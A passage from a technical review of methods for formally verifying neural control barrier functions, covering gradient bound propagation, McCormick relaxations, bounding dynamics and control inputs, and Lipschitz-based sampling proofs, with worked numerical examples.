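Zhang and colleagues state that their derivative ranges are never wider than CROWN's, and that this makes their final gradient bounds strictly tighter. Their results do not fully support the second claim. For a Dubins car (a simple model of a steered vehicle) with ordinary training and α = 0.1, LightCROWN certified 47.9% of the regions and the CROWN-based baseline certified 50.5%. They attribute such reversals to LightCROWN's bounds on the barrier's time derivative clustering near zero, where a small extra term is enough to make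 certification fail in many regions. But if those bounds were at least as tight as the baseline's in every region, LightCROWN would certify every region the baseline does, regardless of clustering. The bounds must therefore be looser in some regions. A plausible cause is that intervals don't preserve the link between gradient and state.

All their barrier networks have a single hidden layer, so their tests never use the step that multiplies one varying layer by another.

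### Multiplying one layer's derivatives by the next

With two or more hidden layers, Jᵢ₊₁ and Δᵢ both vary over the box, and the verifier has to relax their product. Vertovec and colleagues do this for smooth activations with a recursion that starts at the output and ends with linear bounds on the gradient,

Πx + π ≤ ∇N(x) ≤ Π̄x + π̄,

which hold separately for each entry. Each step takes in one more layer:

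1. Linear bounds on the product of the later layers are already available, in terms of yᵢ₊₁. Since yᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ₊₁σ(yᵢ) + bᵢ₊₁, the verifier replaces σ(yᵢ) by its upper or lower lines, chosen by sign, and obtains bounds in terms of yᵢ.
2. It encloses σ′(yᵢ) between two lines and multiplies them by the constant weights. This gives linear bounds on the layer's own Jacobian, ΔᵢWᵢ, also in terms of yᵢ.
3. Each entry of the new product is a sum of terms pr, with p from the later layers and r from layer i. The verifier relaxes each term with a weighted average of two McCormick inequalities and puts in the lines for p and r, again chosen by sign.

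After the first layer, the exact equation y₁ = W₁x + b₁ turns the result into bounds in terms of the state. An earlier method by Wicker and others ran a similar backward pass using only intervals. Vertovec and colleagues add linear bounds to this method and bound many regions at once on a graphics processor.

A network with two hidden layers of one neuron each is enough to follow the numbers. Let

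G(x) = tanh(tanh(x) − 1) on [0.5, 1.5].

Its derivative is G′ = p·r, with p = tanh′(tanh(x) − 1) and r = tanh′(x). Vertovec and colleagues give both lines around tanh′ the slope of the secant and move them up or down until they touch the curve. For r this gives

1.0248 − 0.6057x ≤ r ≤ 1.0893 − 0.6057x.

The input of the outer tanh ranges over [−0.538, −0.095], which lies in the middle of the bell. Enclosing p in terms of that input, and then the inner tanh in terms of x, gives

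0.6423 + 0.2325x ≤ p ≤ 0.7271 + 0.2204x.

As plain ranges, r lies in [0.181, 0.786] and p in [0.759, 0.991]. The McCormick inequalities with equal weights, which is the setting that Vertovec and colleagues use in all their experiments, are then

0.4836p + 0.8748r − 0.4582 ≤ pr ≤ 0.4836p + 0.8748r − 0.3878.

Both coefficients are positive, so the lower bound takes both lower lines and the upper bound both upper lines:

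0.749 − 0.417x ≤ G′(x) ≤ 0.917 − 0.423x.

| Method | Range of G′ over the box | Uncertainty at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic with exact ranges | [0.137, 0.779] | 0.642 |
| Recursion with lines | [0.123, 0.705] | 0.162 |
| True values | [0.179, 0.597] | 0 |

Interval arithmetic is no longer exact, because p rises with x while r falls. The recursion gives a narrower range overall and provides far more information about each state.

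The McCormick step contributes 0.070 of the remaining 0.162, the lines around r contribute 0.056, and the lines around p contribute 0.035. With equal weights, the McCormick gap is always half the product of the widths of p's and r's ranges. On a small enough box, halving the box roughly halves both ranges, so this gap shrinks to about a quarter of its size.

(One formula in the appendix by Vertovec and colleagues needs correcting before anyone implements it. For tanh on a range that contains zero, it prints the tangent at the left endpoint as the lower line. On [−0.5, 1.5] that line reaches 1.11 at the right end, where tanh is 0.905, so it is not a lower bound. The line through the same endpoint with the smaller of the two endpoint slopes is valid on every such range, because tanh′ is never smaller inside a range than at the lower of its two ends.)

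### ReLU networks and the Clarke Jacobian

The derivative of ReLU is 0 for negative inputs, 1 for positive inputs, and undefined at zero. A ReLU network therefore has no gradient on the surfaces where one of its neurons switches on or off, and a trajectory may well run along such a surface. The standard remedy is Clarke's generalised derivative, which consists of the limits of gradients at nearby points where the function is differentiable, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For ReLU at zero, it is the interval [0, 1]. For a whole network, it is a set of matrices called the Clarke Jacobian, which contains only the ordinary gradient wherever the network is smooth.

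The derivative condition still holds if q is non-negative for every member of this set. Along a trajectory, h(x(t)) is differentiable at almost every time, and at those times its rate of change is g·f(x) for some g in the set.

Shi and colleagues bound the set with the earlier chain rule, allowing an entry of Δᵢ to take any value in [0, 1] where its neuron's input is zero. The resulting set may be too large. For example, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its slope is 1, but at x = 0 the chain rule allows every slope from 0 to 2. The extra slopes can loosen the bounds, but the bounds remain valid because the true slopes are always included.

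If a neuron's pre-activation range over a box excludes zero, its derivative Δ is fixed at 0 or 1, and the product JΔ is exactly linear in J. If the range contains zero, the verifier can only bound Δ to [0, 1], so it has to enclose JΔ for every such Δ and every J in a range [L, U].

For a given J, the product runs from min(J, 0) to max(J, 0). If L and U have the same sign, these limits are already linear. If L < 0 < U, the upper limit has the shape of a ReLU and the lower limit is a ReLU turned upside down, and Shi and colleagues join the endpoints of each:

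−L(J − U)/(U − L) ≤ JΔ ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

For J in [−1.5, 1.5], the upper limit is 0 at the left end and 1.5 at the right end, and the line through those points is 0.5J + 0.75. The lower limit is −1.5 at the left end and 0 at the right end, which gives 0.5J − 0.75. The two lines are 1.5 apart throughout, whereas the interval [−1.5, 1.5] has a width of 3. Shi and colleagues prove that no other valid line is closer at any point inside the range, so there is no slope to tune, unlike for ReLU itself.

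A weighted average of the McCormick inequalities gives the same lines. For J in [−1.5, 1.5] and Δ in [0, 1], the two lower inequalities are JΔ ≥ −1.5Δ and JΔ ≥ J + 1.5Δ − 1.5. The first alone gives a lower bound of only −1.5, because Δ may be 1. Averaging the two cancels the Δ terms and leaves JΔ ≥ 0.5J − 0.75. If the range of J is not symmetric about zero, the Δ terms cancel only with unequal weights, so a verifier that always takes the plain average is a little looser on ReLU networks than it needs to be.

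The lines depend on J but not on the pre-activation or the state, so the backward pass ends at the constant matrix Wₙ and gives a fixed range for each entry of the gradient. Shi and colleagues extend the method to tanh and similar functions by letting Δ vary over the range of σ′ instead of [0, 1], but the resulting ranges are still fixed. The relaxations by Li and colleagues account for how σ′ changes with its input, which is why the bounds on N′ could slope with x.

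### RecurJac, the interval version

RecurJac, a recursive algorithm from 2019, was one of the faster ways to bound a gradient over a region before the work of Shi and colleagues. Its inventors did not describe it as bound propagation, but Shi and colleagues show that it is equivalent to the same procedure with horizontal lines. Where L < 0 < U, RecurJac bounds JΔ between L·d and U·d, where d is the largest possible value of the activation derivative. For ReLU, this interval is [L, U]. RecurJac also uses intervals for most neurons whose derivative is fixed at 0 or 1, even though the product there is exactly linear and needs no relaxation. With these choices, the framework of Shi and colleagues computes the same numbers as RecurJac.

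A horizontal line gives a bound that doesn't depend on the later layers, so contributions that should cancel no longer do. For example, if two undecided neurons have the same outgoing weights, they share one value of J in [−1.5, 1.5]. If their incoming weights are +1 and −1, together they contribute JΔ₁ − JΔ₂ to the gradient. Bounding each term separately with an interval gives [−3, 3]. With the sloping lines, the terms in J cancel, and the upper bound is (0.5J + 0.75) − (0.5J − 0.75) = 1.5. The lower bound is likewise −1.5, and the resulting range [−1.5, 1.5] is exact.

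Shi and colleagues also tested their bounds on a task that needs only the sign of a gradient entry. They trained a network with 512 neurons per hidden layer to predict from census data whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they varied one feature at a time over its full range and tried to prove that the prediction always rises with it. On this network, their bounds proved this modestly more often than RecurJac's did. The rates were 40% against 32% for age, 5% against 0% for capital gains, and 98% against 95% for weekly working hours.

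### How looseness builds up with depth

Each additional layer loosens the gradient bounds. Errors accumulate in the pre-activation ranges, which widens the ranges of σ′ and the gap between the lines that bound it. The later layers' part of the gradient is then also uncertain, and the McCormick gap grows with the widths of both this part and σ′. The resulting error is multiplied by every weight matrix between that layer and the input. Each multiplication adds up the errors of all the neurons in a layer with positive signs, although the true contributions have mixed signs and partly cancel. Li and colleagues name the many multiplications as a main obstacle to verifying systems with more state variables.

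Shi and colleagues measured the effect on small ReLU classifiers with 16 inputs and 32 neurons in each hidden layer. They compared upper bounds on the largest sum of absolute gradient entries in a region, which is also a Lipschitz constant of the network. Smaller upper bounds are tighter.

| Layers | Exact value | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues | The same, with splitting on neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
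| 2 | 15.42 | 15.45 | 16.00 | 15.42 |
| 4 | 12.32 | 13.95 | 13.24 | 12.36 |
| 8 | not found in 1,000 seconds | 195.16 | 35.64 | 30.32 |

With two layers, the methods give similar bounds, and RecurJac's is slightly tighter than the one from the sloping lines before splitting. The proof that those lines are the best possible covers only one neuron with given ranges, so it does not guarantee a tighter final bound. With eight layers, splitting gives an upper bound of 30.32 on the true value, so RecurJac's bound is at least six times too large. It is also larger than 180.87, the product of the norms of the weight matrices, which uses no information about the region.

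The size of the region matters as much as the depth. Shi and colleagues tested a three-layer network with 64 neurons per hidden layer, varying how far each input could move from its central value. At a distance of 0.01, RecurJac and the sloping lines both gave the exact value of 15.49. At 0.1, RecurJac gave 20.25 and the sloping lines gave 17.45. At 0.2, they gave 65.28 and 40.34, both worse than the 33.02 from multiplying the norms.

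## How do gradient bounds and dynamics give a bound on the time derivative?

The derivative margin is a sum with one product for each state variable, plus the term in h:

q(x) = p₁f₁ + … + pₙfₙ + αh.

Here pᵢ is an entry of the gradient ∇h, and fᵢ is the rate of change of the state variable xᵢ. The verifier already has bounds on h and every pᵢ over a box of states. It must also bound every fᵢ and multiply those bounds by the gradient bounds. This multiplication usually causes most of the loss of precision.

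### Enclosing the dynamics

The laws of motion are often short formulas, so several practical methods can bound their values. The Darboux system, a two-variable test problem that Vertovec and colleagues use, contains the expression 2x₁² − x₁ in its second equation. For x₁ in [0, 0.4], this expression ranges from −0.125 to 0.

Interval arithmetic gives [0, 0.32] for 2x₁² and [−0.4, 0] for −x₁, so the sum lies in [−0.4, 0.32]. This interval is nearly six times as wide as the true range because of the dependency problem. If every variable occurs only once in a formula, as in e^(−x₁) + x₂ − 1, the interval is exact.

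The verifier can instead treat the formula as part of the computation graph and relax each operation. The tangent at the midpoint puts x₁² above 0.4x₁ − 0.04, and the secant puts it below 0.4x₁. Doubling these lines and subtracting x₁ gives

−0.2x₁ − 0.08 ≤ 2x₁² − x₁ ≤ −0.2x₁,

which is a range of [−0.16, 0]. α,β-CROWN works this way. The list of supported operations in the tutorial by Li and colleagues includes division, powers, exponentials, logarithms, square roots and the trigonometric functions, which is enough to write down most mechanical systems. A user writes the dynamics as ordinary code in PyTorch, a machine learning library, and derives nothing by hand. The same procedure works if the dynamics are themselves a trained network.

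Vertovec and colleagues use a first-order Taylor expansion with a certified remainder. They expand each component of f around a point c in the region:

fᵢ(x) = fᵢ(c) + ∇fᵢ(c)·(x − c) + R(x), where R(x) = ½(x − c)ᵀH(ξ)(x − c).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of fᵢ, and ξ is an unknown point in the region, so the verifier bounds H over the whole region to get an interval that must contain R. This places fᵢ between two parallel linear functions. For 2x₁² − x₁ with c = 0.2, the value is −0.12, the slope is −0.2 and the second derivative is 4 everywhere, so R = 2(x₁ − 0.2)² lies in [0, 0.08]. This gives the same two lines as before because the formula is quadratic, which need not hold for other formulas.

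| Method | Range of 2x₁² − x₁ for x₁ in [0, 0.4] |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−0.4, 0.32] |
| Linear relaxation of each operation | [−0.16, 0] |
| Taylor expansion with remainder | [−0.16, 0] |
| True range | [−0.125, 0] |

Halving the region's width cuts the remainder to about a quarter, so the expansion is very accurate on small regions, but it can be useless on large ones. For example, expanding sin(x) around 0 on [−π, π] bounds the remainder only to within ±4.9, although the sine itself stays within [−1, 1]. The method also needs a function with continuous second derivatives, while operation-by-operation relaxation can handle absolute values and other functions with kinks.

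*Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also uses a Taylor expansion, but bounds the remainder through the norm of the Hessian. The norm ignores which way the function bends, so in the example the remainder would be [−0.08, 0.08], twice as wide.

(The remainder formula that Vertovec and colleagues print needs a correction. It multiplies the lower limit of the quadratic term by the lower limit of the second derivative, which gives a wrong result for functions that bend downwards. Taking the smallest and largest of all four products of limits, as interval arithmetic does, repairs it.)

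### Multiplying ranges

In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024) simplify the minimisation of q over the box by letting h, its gradient and the rate of change of the state vary independently, each within its own range. They avoid minimising q directly because an optimiser would need the network's second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. In the simplified problem, the verifier handles each state variable separately. It multiplies each endpoint of the gradient component's range by each endpoint of the variable's rate of change, and takes the smallest of the four products. It then adds up these minima and α times the lower bound on h.

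This takes a few multiplications per state variable and requires only bounds on the network's value and gradient. The result is a valid lower bound if each range contains every value its quantity can take, because the independent combinations then include all the real ones. Wang and colleagues suggest finding the range of the dynamics with Taylor models "or sampling", but sampling doesn't meet this requirement because it may miss the extremes, in which case the method is no longer sound.

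In the running example on [−0.5, 0.5], N′ lies in [−0.606, 0.606] and the dynamics −x lie in [−0.5, 0.5]. Both ranges are exact. The smallest product of endpoints is −0.606 × 0.5 = −0.303, so ḣ ≥ −0.303. What this means for q depends on the bound on h:

| Bound on h | Lower bound on q | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic, h ≥ −0.076 | −0.379 | unknown |
| Linear bound propagation, h ≥ 0.367 | 0.064 | proved |
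| True minimum of q | 0.523 | |

The better bound on h is just enough to prove the condition on this box. The true minimum is 0.459 higher than the computed bound. The ranges of N′, −x and h in the second calculation are all exact, so the whole gap comes from combining them.

Most of the loss, 0.303, comes from the product. The calculation multiplies a slope of −0.606, which occurs at x = 0.5, by a rate of change of 0.5, which occurs at x = −0.5. At any single state, N′ and −x have the same sign or are both zero, so ḣ is never negative. The remaining 0.156 comes from the addition, because ḣ is smallest at the centre of the box and h is smallest at its ends. In a system with more state variables, every product can add to the loss.

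### Keeping the state in the product

Linear bounds on the gradient and the dynamics contain the state, so a verifier can try to preserve the connection between the two factors. Write p for a gradient entry and r for the matching rate of change. Vertovec and colleagues take a weighted average of the two lower McCormick inequalities, with weight η between 0 and 1:

pr ≥ C_r·p + C_p·r − (η·p_L·r_L + (1 − η)·p_U·r_U),

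where C_r = η·r_L + (1 − η)·r_U and C_p = η·p_L + (1 − η)·p_U. The verifier then replaces p and r by their linear bounds, chosen by the signs of C_r and C_p, and obtains a linear function of x. Adding these functions for all state variables, together with α times the linear lower bound on h, gives a single linear lower bound on q, which is easy to minimise.

α,β-CROWN arrives at a bound of the same kind in one backward pass. In the example code by Li and colleagues for a Lyapunov function, the dynamics, the controller and the network are three separate modules. A special Jacobian operation produces the gradient, and the next line multiplies it entry by entry with the rate of change of the state and adds the products. The backward pass starts from that sum. At each multiplication it applies a McCormick relaxation, which sends one coefficient into the gradient nodes and the other into the dynamics.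 All these contributions, and for a barrier also the one from αh, meet again at x.

This method takes more computation than intervals because, for n state variables, the verifier must track n coefficients for each of the n gradient entries and each of the n rates of change, as well as their plain ranges. The network can have any activation function whose value and derivative have linear relaxations.

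The interval [0.5, 1] shows how much this can improve the bound. N′ lies in [−0.929, −0.606] and −x lies in [−1, −0.5] on this interval. Multiplying these ranges gives ḣ ≥ 0.303, which is exact because both factors are closest to zero at x = 0.5. But h reaches its minimum of −0.036 at x = 1, so adding the two bounds gives only q ≥ 0.267, while the true minimum of q is 0.670.

Lines around the two tanh′ terms give N′ ≤ −0.606 − 0.647(x − 0.5) on this interval. With the second McCormick inequality alone (η = 0), the bounds are

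ḣ ≥ 0.303 + 0.929(x − 0.5)
h ≥ 0.367 − 0.806(x − 0.5)
q ≥ 0.670 + 0.123(x − 0.5).

The fall in h cancels the rise in ḣ, and the minimum of the sum is 0.670, the true value. Equal weights give a bound of 0.589, so the weights are worth tuning, much like the slopes in α-CROWN.

On [−0.5, 0.5], however, the McCormick inequalities give no better bound than intervals, as with x². Equal weights leave the constant −0.303, and any other weights are worse. The margin is again 0.064.

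The bounds on the gradient are not to blame for this. The lines from the previous section place N′ within 0.064 of −1.245x at every state in the box. Multiplying them by −x gives

ḣ ≥ 1.245x² − 0.064|x|,

and the minimum of the right-hand side is −0.0008, almost exactly the true minimum of 0. The information is there, and the relaxation of the product throws it away. The McCormick inequalities have to hold for every pair of values in the two ranges, including p = −0.606 with r = 0.5, which no state produces. Minimising the quadratic exactly would avoid the loss. With one state variable that is simple, but with many, minimising a quadratic of this kind over a box is a hard problem in general. Verifiers therefore accept the loss and use smaller boxes.

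### A piecewise-linear bound for ReLU networks

Hu and colleagues take advantage of a simplification that ReLU networks offer. The bounds on such a network's gradient are constants, so in each product only the rate of change r varies with the state. For a given r, the smallest possible product is p_L·r if r is positive and p_U·r if r is negative. In one formula,

pr ≥ p_L·max(0, r) + p_U·min(0, r).

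They then replace r by its linear bounds from the Taylor expansion, choosing the upper or lower one by the signs of p_L and p_U. Since min(0, r) = −max(0, −r), every term on the right-hand side is a ReLU of a linear function of x. The sum of these terms and αh is therefore another ReLU network, slightly larger than the original, and an ordinary verifier can bound its output. (Hu and colleagues define the safe side as the one where the network is negative, so they bound from above. The formula here is the mirror image of theirs.)

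This method preserves the link between the dynamics and h but not the one between the gradient and the state. The formula needs only a constant range for p, so it would also work for a tanh network if the verifier discarded the slopes of the gradient bounds. Doing this in the running example makes it possible to compare all the methods:

| How the verifier bounds the product | q on [−0.5, 0.5] | q on [0.5, 1] |
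|---|---|---|
| Interval product | 0.064 | 0.267 |
| Formula of Hu and colleagues | 0.064 | 0.570 |
| McCormick, equal weights | 0.064 | 0.589 |
| McCormick, best weight | 0.064 | 0.670 |
| True minimum | 0.523 | 0.670 |

If r changes sign within the box, the right-hand side of the formula has a bend at r = 0 and rises more steeply on the left. A single CROWN pass has to bound it from below with a straight line. The best such line is the secant, and the McCormick inequalities give the same line for a constant range of p if the weight is chosen to make C_r zero. The formula has an advantage over the McCormick inequalities when the verifier splits on the sign of r, because it is then exact on each side.

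Hu and colleagues tested their method on three simulated robots: a Dubins car with three state variables, a point robot with four and a planar quadrotor with six. The barrier networks had hidden layers of 16, 64 and 16 neurons. They divided the state space into a grid of boxes, 20 along each dimension, and kept those that contain part of the barrier's boundary. Each method's score is the share of these boxes on which it proves the condition. They compared their method with others, including the interval product of Wang and colleagues, which had the same limit on splitting. The results below are for barriers trained in the ordinary way.

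| System and method | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car, interval product | 61.7% | 49.2% | 44.8% |
| Dubins car, Hu and colleagues | 70.0% | 72.9% | 70.6% |
| Point robot, interval product | 38.4% | 35.5% | 31.7% |
| Point robot, Hu and colleagues | 40.4% | 40.1% | 39.1% |
| Planar quadrotor, interval product | 31.4% | 31.9% | 29.0% |
| Planar quadrotor, Hu and colleagues | 35.4% | 38.2% | 34.1% |

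As α rises from 0.1 to 1, the interval method's score on the car falls by 17 percentage points. On the boundary h is zero, so α matters only because each box also contains states on either side. The condition could in principle be failing in more boxes, but at α = 1 the method of Hu and colleagues proves it for 70.6% of all the boxes. So on at least a quarter of them, the condition holds but the interval method can't prove it. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the accumulated error of interval arithmetic. That fits the running example, where the interval method loses precision by adding the worst case of ḣ to α times the worst case of h.

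The advantage is largest on coarse grids, where each box is big. It is smaller for barriers from adversarial training, which concentrates on the worst states. With these barriers, the scores for the car at α = 0.1 are 77.8% and 75.0%. Under either kind of training, both methods leave more than half of the boxes unproved for the quadrotor.

These results give little indication of how the formula would compare with McCormick relaxation, because both comparison methods use intervals for the product. Vertovec and colleagues also didn't compare their method with ReLU verifiers, explaining that their networks use tanh.

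### Choosing the control input

So far the controller has been part of f. A control barrier function leaves the input free and requires only that at every state some admissible input satisfies the condition. Many mechanical systems are control-affine, meaning that the input u enters linearly:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

The margin is then

q(x) = ∇h·f + max over u of (v(x)·u) + αh, where v(x) = ∇h·g

has one entry for each input. The expression is linear in u. If the set of admissible inputs is a polytope, such as a box, the maximum is therefore always at one of its vertices. Li and colleagues put this maximum over vertices into the computation graph and have α,β-CROWN verify it. A box of m inputs has 2^m vertices, so a vehicle with four motors has 16.

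Hu and colleagues avoid listing the vertices, since in a box they can choose each input separately. The best choice for uⱼ is its upper limit where vⱼ is positive and its lower limit where vⱼ is negative. If the input enters the dynamics nonlinearly, the best choice may not be a vertex. The verifier can still try any finite list of inputs, because it needs only one that works. However, it may fail to prove a condition that is true.

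vⱼ may change sign within a box of states, in which case different states need different inputs. Hu and colleagues fix one input for each box and choose again whenever they split a box. This is sound because an input that works at every state in the box shows that each state has a working input. Their example is a mass on a line, with position x₁ in [−0.1, 0], velocity x₂ in [−0.1, 0.1] and an acceleration between −1 and 1 as the input. The barrier has two neurons. In this box, the first can be active only at positive velocities and requires an acceleration of −1 when active, while the second can be active only at negative velocities and requires +1. No proof succeeds with −1 for the whole box, so they split it at x₂ = 0 and give each half its own input.

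The best single input for a whole box of states need not be a vertex of the input set, even though the best input at each state is one. For example, consider maximizing vu over an input u in [−1, 1], where v ranges over [−1, 1] across the box. The maximum at each state is |v|, which is at least 0. Holding u at either vertex guarantees only vu ≥ −1, while u = 0 guarantees vu ≥ 0. A verifier that includes the maximum in its graph can find such an input. Let a and b be the values at the two vertices, and write max(a, b) as a + max(0, b − a). Replacing the ReLU with its lower linear bound, s(b − a), gives (1 − s)a + sb, which is the value for an input partway between the vertices. Tuning the slope s therefore searches for the best mixture of the two.

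The formula that Vertovec and colleagues print for this step contains an error, which can be seen with the same numbers. It bounds the contribution of one input from below by the larger of v_L·u_L and v_L·u_U, where v_L is the lower bound on v. With v and u both in [−1, 1], this gives a bound of 1, but the contribution is 0 when v is 0. When u_L is negative, v·u_L is smallest at v_U, the upper bound on v, so the first term should be v_U·u_L, which gives a bound of −1. Both of their test systems with free inputs have negative lower limits, so the correction matters to anyone who implements the method from the paper. The printed formula doesn't show whether their code has the same error, so their results may or may not be affected.

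The alternative is to fix the controller, typically another neural network, and include it in the graph, which removes the maximum. The backward pass then runs through the controller to the state, so it also captures, to linear accuracy, how the input varies with the state. The code by Li and colleagues does this.

With a free input, the proof shows that a safe input exists at every state in the set, but the system is safe only if something selects that input. A program called a safety filter often does this by changing the controller's proposed input as little as necessary to satisfy the condition. With a fixed controller, the proof covers only that controller. Hu and colleagues object that this can reject a good barrier because one controller violates the condition. The objection is fair if a filter will be running, but if the network controller will drive the system alone, the verifier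 needs to find its violations.

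## Can a Lipschitz constant replace bound propagation?

Tests at finitely many states can prove the derivative condition if something limits how much the margin q can change between them. A Lipschitz constant of q sets such a limit. It is any number L for which

|q(x) − q(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖

for all states x and y in the region. Suppose an engineer evaluates q at a state c and finds q(c) > Lr. Then q is positive at every state within distance r of c, because it can't fall by more than Lr on the way there. When such neighbourhoods cover the whole region, the proof is complete.

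The Lipschitz argument doesn't require relaxing the network's operations. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey of the field, calls this strategy convenient because it applies to any Lipschitz-continuous condition without much overhead. The survey also notes that a valid Lipschitz constant L may be hard to find or very loose.

### Three samples for the running example

In the running example q(x) = −xN′(x) + N(x) − 1, and differentiating gives

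q′ = −N′ − xN″ + N′ = −xN″.

The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.770 in size, and N″ is the difference of two such terms, so |N″| ≤ 1.54. Since |x| ≤ 1 on the region, |q′| ≤ 1.54, so L = 1.54 is a valid Lipschitz constant for q.

Samples at −2/3, 0 and 2/3 each have to cover a distance of 1/3, over which q can fall by at most 1.54/3 = 0.513. At these samples, q is 0.762, 0.523 and 0.762. All three values exceed 0.513, so the condition holds on the whole of [−1, 1].

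The proof succeeds at x = 0 with a margin of only 0.010. Two samples at ±1/2 would not be enough, because Lr would be 0.77 and q is only 0.670 there. The steepest slope of q on the region is about 0.557, and two samples would be enough if L had that value. L is nearly three times too large because it combines the largest |x| with the largest curvature of each neuron, and these occur at different states.

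With the same spacing along every axis, n state variables require 3ⁿ samples, which is 243 for the five-dimensional car and 531,441 for a system with twelve variables. These counts apply when distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. With Euclidean distance, the grid has to be finer, because the corners of a cell are √n times as far from its centre as the faces are. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) draws its samples at random, but the number it requires still rises exponentially with the dimension, and its guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

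### Why a bound on the gradient is not enough

For a general system, the product rule gives

∇q = Hf + Jᵀ∇h + α∇h,

where H is the Hessian of h and J is the Jacobian of the dynamics. Let G be an upper bound on the size of ∇h over the region, F one on the size of f, K a Lipschitz constant of f, and M a Lipschitz constant of ∇h, which for a smooth network is a bound on the norm of H. Then

L = MF + GK + αG

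is a Lipschitz constant of q. Bound propagation needs G or something like it, but the sampling proof also needs M, a bound on the network's second derivatives.

The rippled function h̃ from the first section shows why. Its slope never exceeds 4.1 on the region, but its second derivative reaches about 1,974. With that example's 201 samples, r is 0.005 and Lr is about 9.9, far above any sampled margin, so the sampling argument correctly fails to certify h̃. The bound on the slope alone would not be enough to distinguish h̃ from a harmless function.

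A ReLU network has no M because its gradient jumps. In general q then jumps too, so this proof needs a smooth activation such as tanh. Discrete-time conditions avoid the problem because V(f(x)) − V(x) has a Lipschitz constant K + 1 times that of V, and this bound involves only first derivatives. This is probably why so much of the control work that uses the argument is in discrete time.

The general formula can also give a much looser bound than a calculation by hand. In the running example, G = 0.929 and F = K = α = 1, so the formula gives L = 1.54 + 0.929 + 0.929 = 3.40. It adds the sizes of −N′ and +N′, even though the two terms cancel. A proof with evenly spaced samples then needs seven samples instead of three. In five dimensions, the same change in spacing would increase the number of samples from 243 to 16,807.

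It is worth comparing the resulting bounds with those from the previous section, using one sample at the centre of each box and constants that hold on that box:

| How the lower bound on q is found | [−0.5, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Sample, with L from the general formula | −0.467 | −0.044 |
| Sample, with L from q′ = −xN″ | 0.138 | 0.421 |
| Bound propagation, interval product | 0.064 | 0.267 |
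| Bound propagation, best McCormick weight | 0.064 | 0.670 |
| True minimum | 0.523 | 0.670 |

On the central box, a Lipschitz proof outperforms bound propagation because it starts from an actual value of q. But getting the good constant requires noticing that two terms cancel. A verifier could find the cancellation automatically by adding ∇q to the computation graph, since both terms reach the same node N′ with coefficients −1 and +1. However, it would still be using bound propagation, now through second derivatives.

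Linear relaxation tightens faster than a Lipschitz bound as boxes shrink. Halving a box's radius r halves the Lipschitz allowance Lr, but it cuts the gap between good linear upper and lower bounds to about a quarter.

### How tight are the constants for networks?

The oldest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the norms of its weight matrices, which works because tanh and ReLU never have a slope above 1. For N, both matrices have norm √2, so the bound is 2 on every region. The steepest slope of N is 0.933 overall and 0.606 on [−0.5, 0.5].

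LipSDP, a method from 2019, takes account of how the neurons combine. Compare two inputs that differ by d, and let a and b be the resulting changes in the outputs of the two tanh neurons. Because the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, both a(a − d) and b(b − d) are at most zero. Now

d² − (a − b)² + 2a(a − d) + 2b(b − d) = (d − a − b)² ≥ 0.

The last two terms on the left can only lower the sum, so d² ≥ (a − b)². The output a − b therefore never changes by more than the input, and 1 is a Lipschitz constant of N. LipSDP searches for the weights, here 2 and 2, that give the smallest constant. For a whole network this search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. It soon requires a lot of computation as layers are added.

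LipMIP encodes the on or off state of each ReLU neuron as an integer variable and finds the exact local constant, but takes even more computation. CLEVER instead estimates the constant by fitting a statistical distribution to sampled slopes. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes CLEVER's estimates as scalable and often tight, but without a formal certificate, so they can't support a proof.

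In 2022 Shi and colleagues compared several methods on a three-layer classifier of handwritten digits, averaging over regions around 100 images.

| Method | Upper bound | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 3,257 | under 0.01 |
| RecurJac | 1,091 | 0.2 |
| LipBaB (intervals with splitting) | 948 | 63 |
| Jacobian bound propagation | 688 | 5 |
| The same, with splitting on neurons | 397 | 52 |

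At its two-minute limit, LipMIP had reached a bound of only 14,219, which is worse than the product of norms. On a much smaller network with 32 neurons per hidden layer, it found the exact constant in 16 seconds, but with 64 neurons it did not finish in 1,000 seconds. The digit classifier was too large for LipSDP.

The layer-norm bound is 8.2 times the best one. If L is too large by that factor, the sampling grid needs 8.2 times as many points along each axis, or about 37,000 times as many in five dimensions.

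Later work has removed much of the difficulty with depth. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) splits the semidefinite program into a sequence of small problems, one per layer, so computation grows only linearly with the number of layers. It also makes the bound local. At each layer, it first bounds each neuron's input over the region, then replaces the slope range [0, 1] with the slopes the activation can have there.

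On a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the product of norms was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient at the centre of the region had a norm of 0.0015. As the region shrank, the certified constants of the two more accurate variants fell almost to that gradient norm, and no valid bound can be smaller. Random deep networks can be almost flat, which makes the improvement look larger than it would for a trained certificate. On a trained digit classifier, the local constants increased the average certified radius by a factor of 6.14 over the product of norms, a useful but much smaller improvement.

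These are still constants for the network's output. In the formula for L they supply G, while M has to come from elsewhere.

### Bounding the second derivatives

Singla and Feizi's *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) writes a network's Hessian as a sum with one term per hidden layer. Each term multiplies the second derivative of that layer's activations twice by the Jacobian of the layers before it and once by the gradient of the layers after it. Bounding each factor bounds the Hessian. Singla and Feizi knew of no earlier provable bounds on the curvature of deep networks.

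One can also build M up layer by layer, as Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab do in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Let a function g feed into a function p. Write L for the Lipschitz constant of a function and M for that of its Jacobian. The chain rule gives

M(p∘g) ≤ M(p)·L(g)² + L(p)·M(g).

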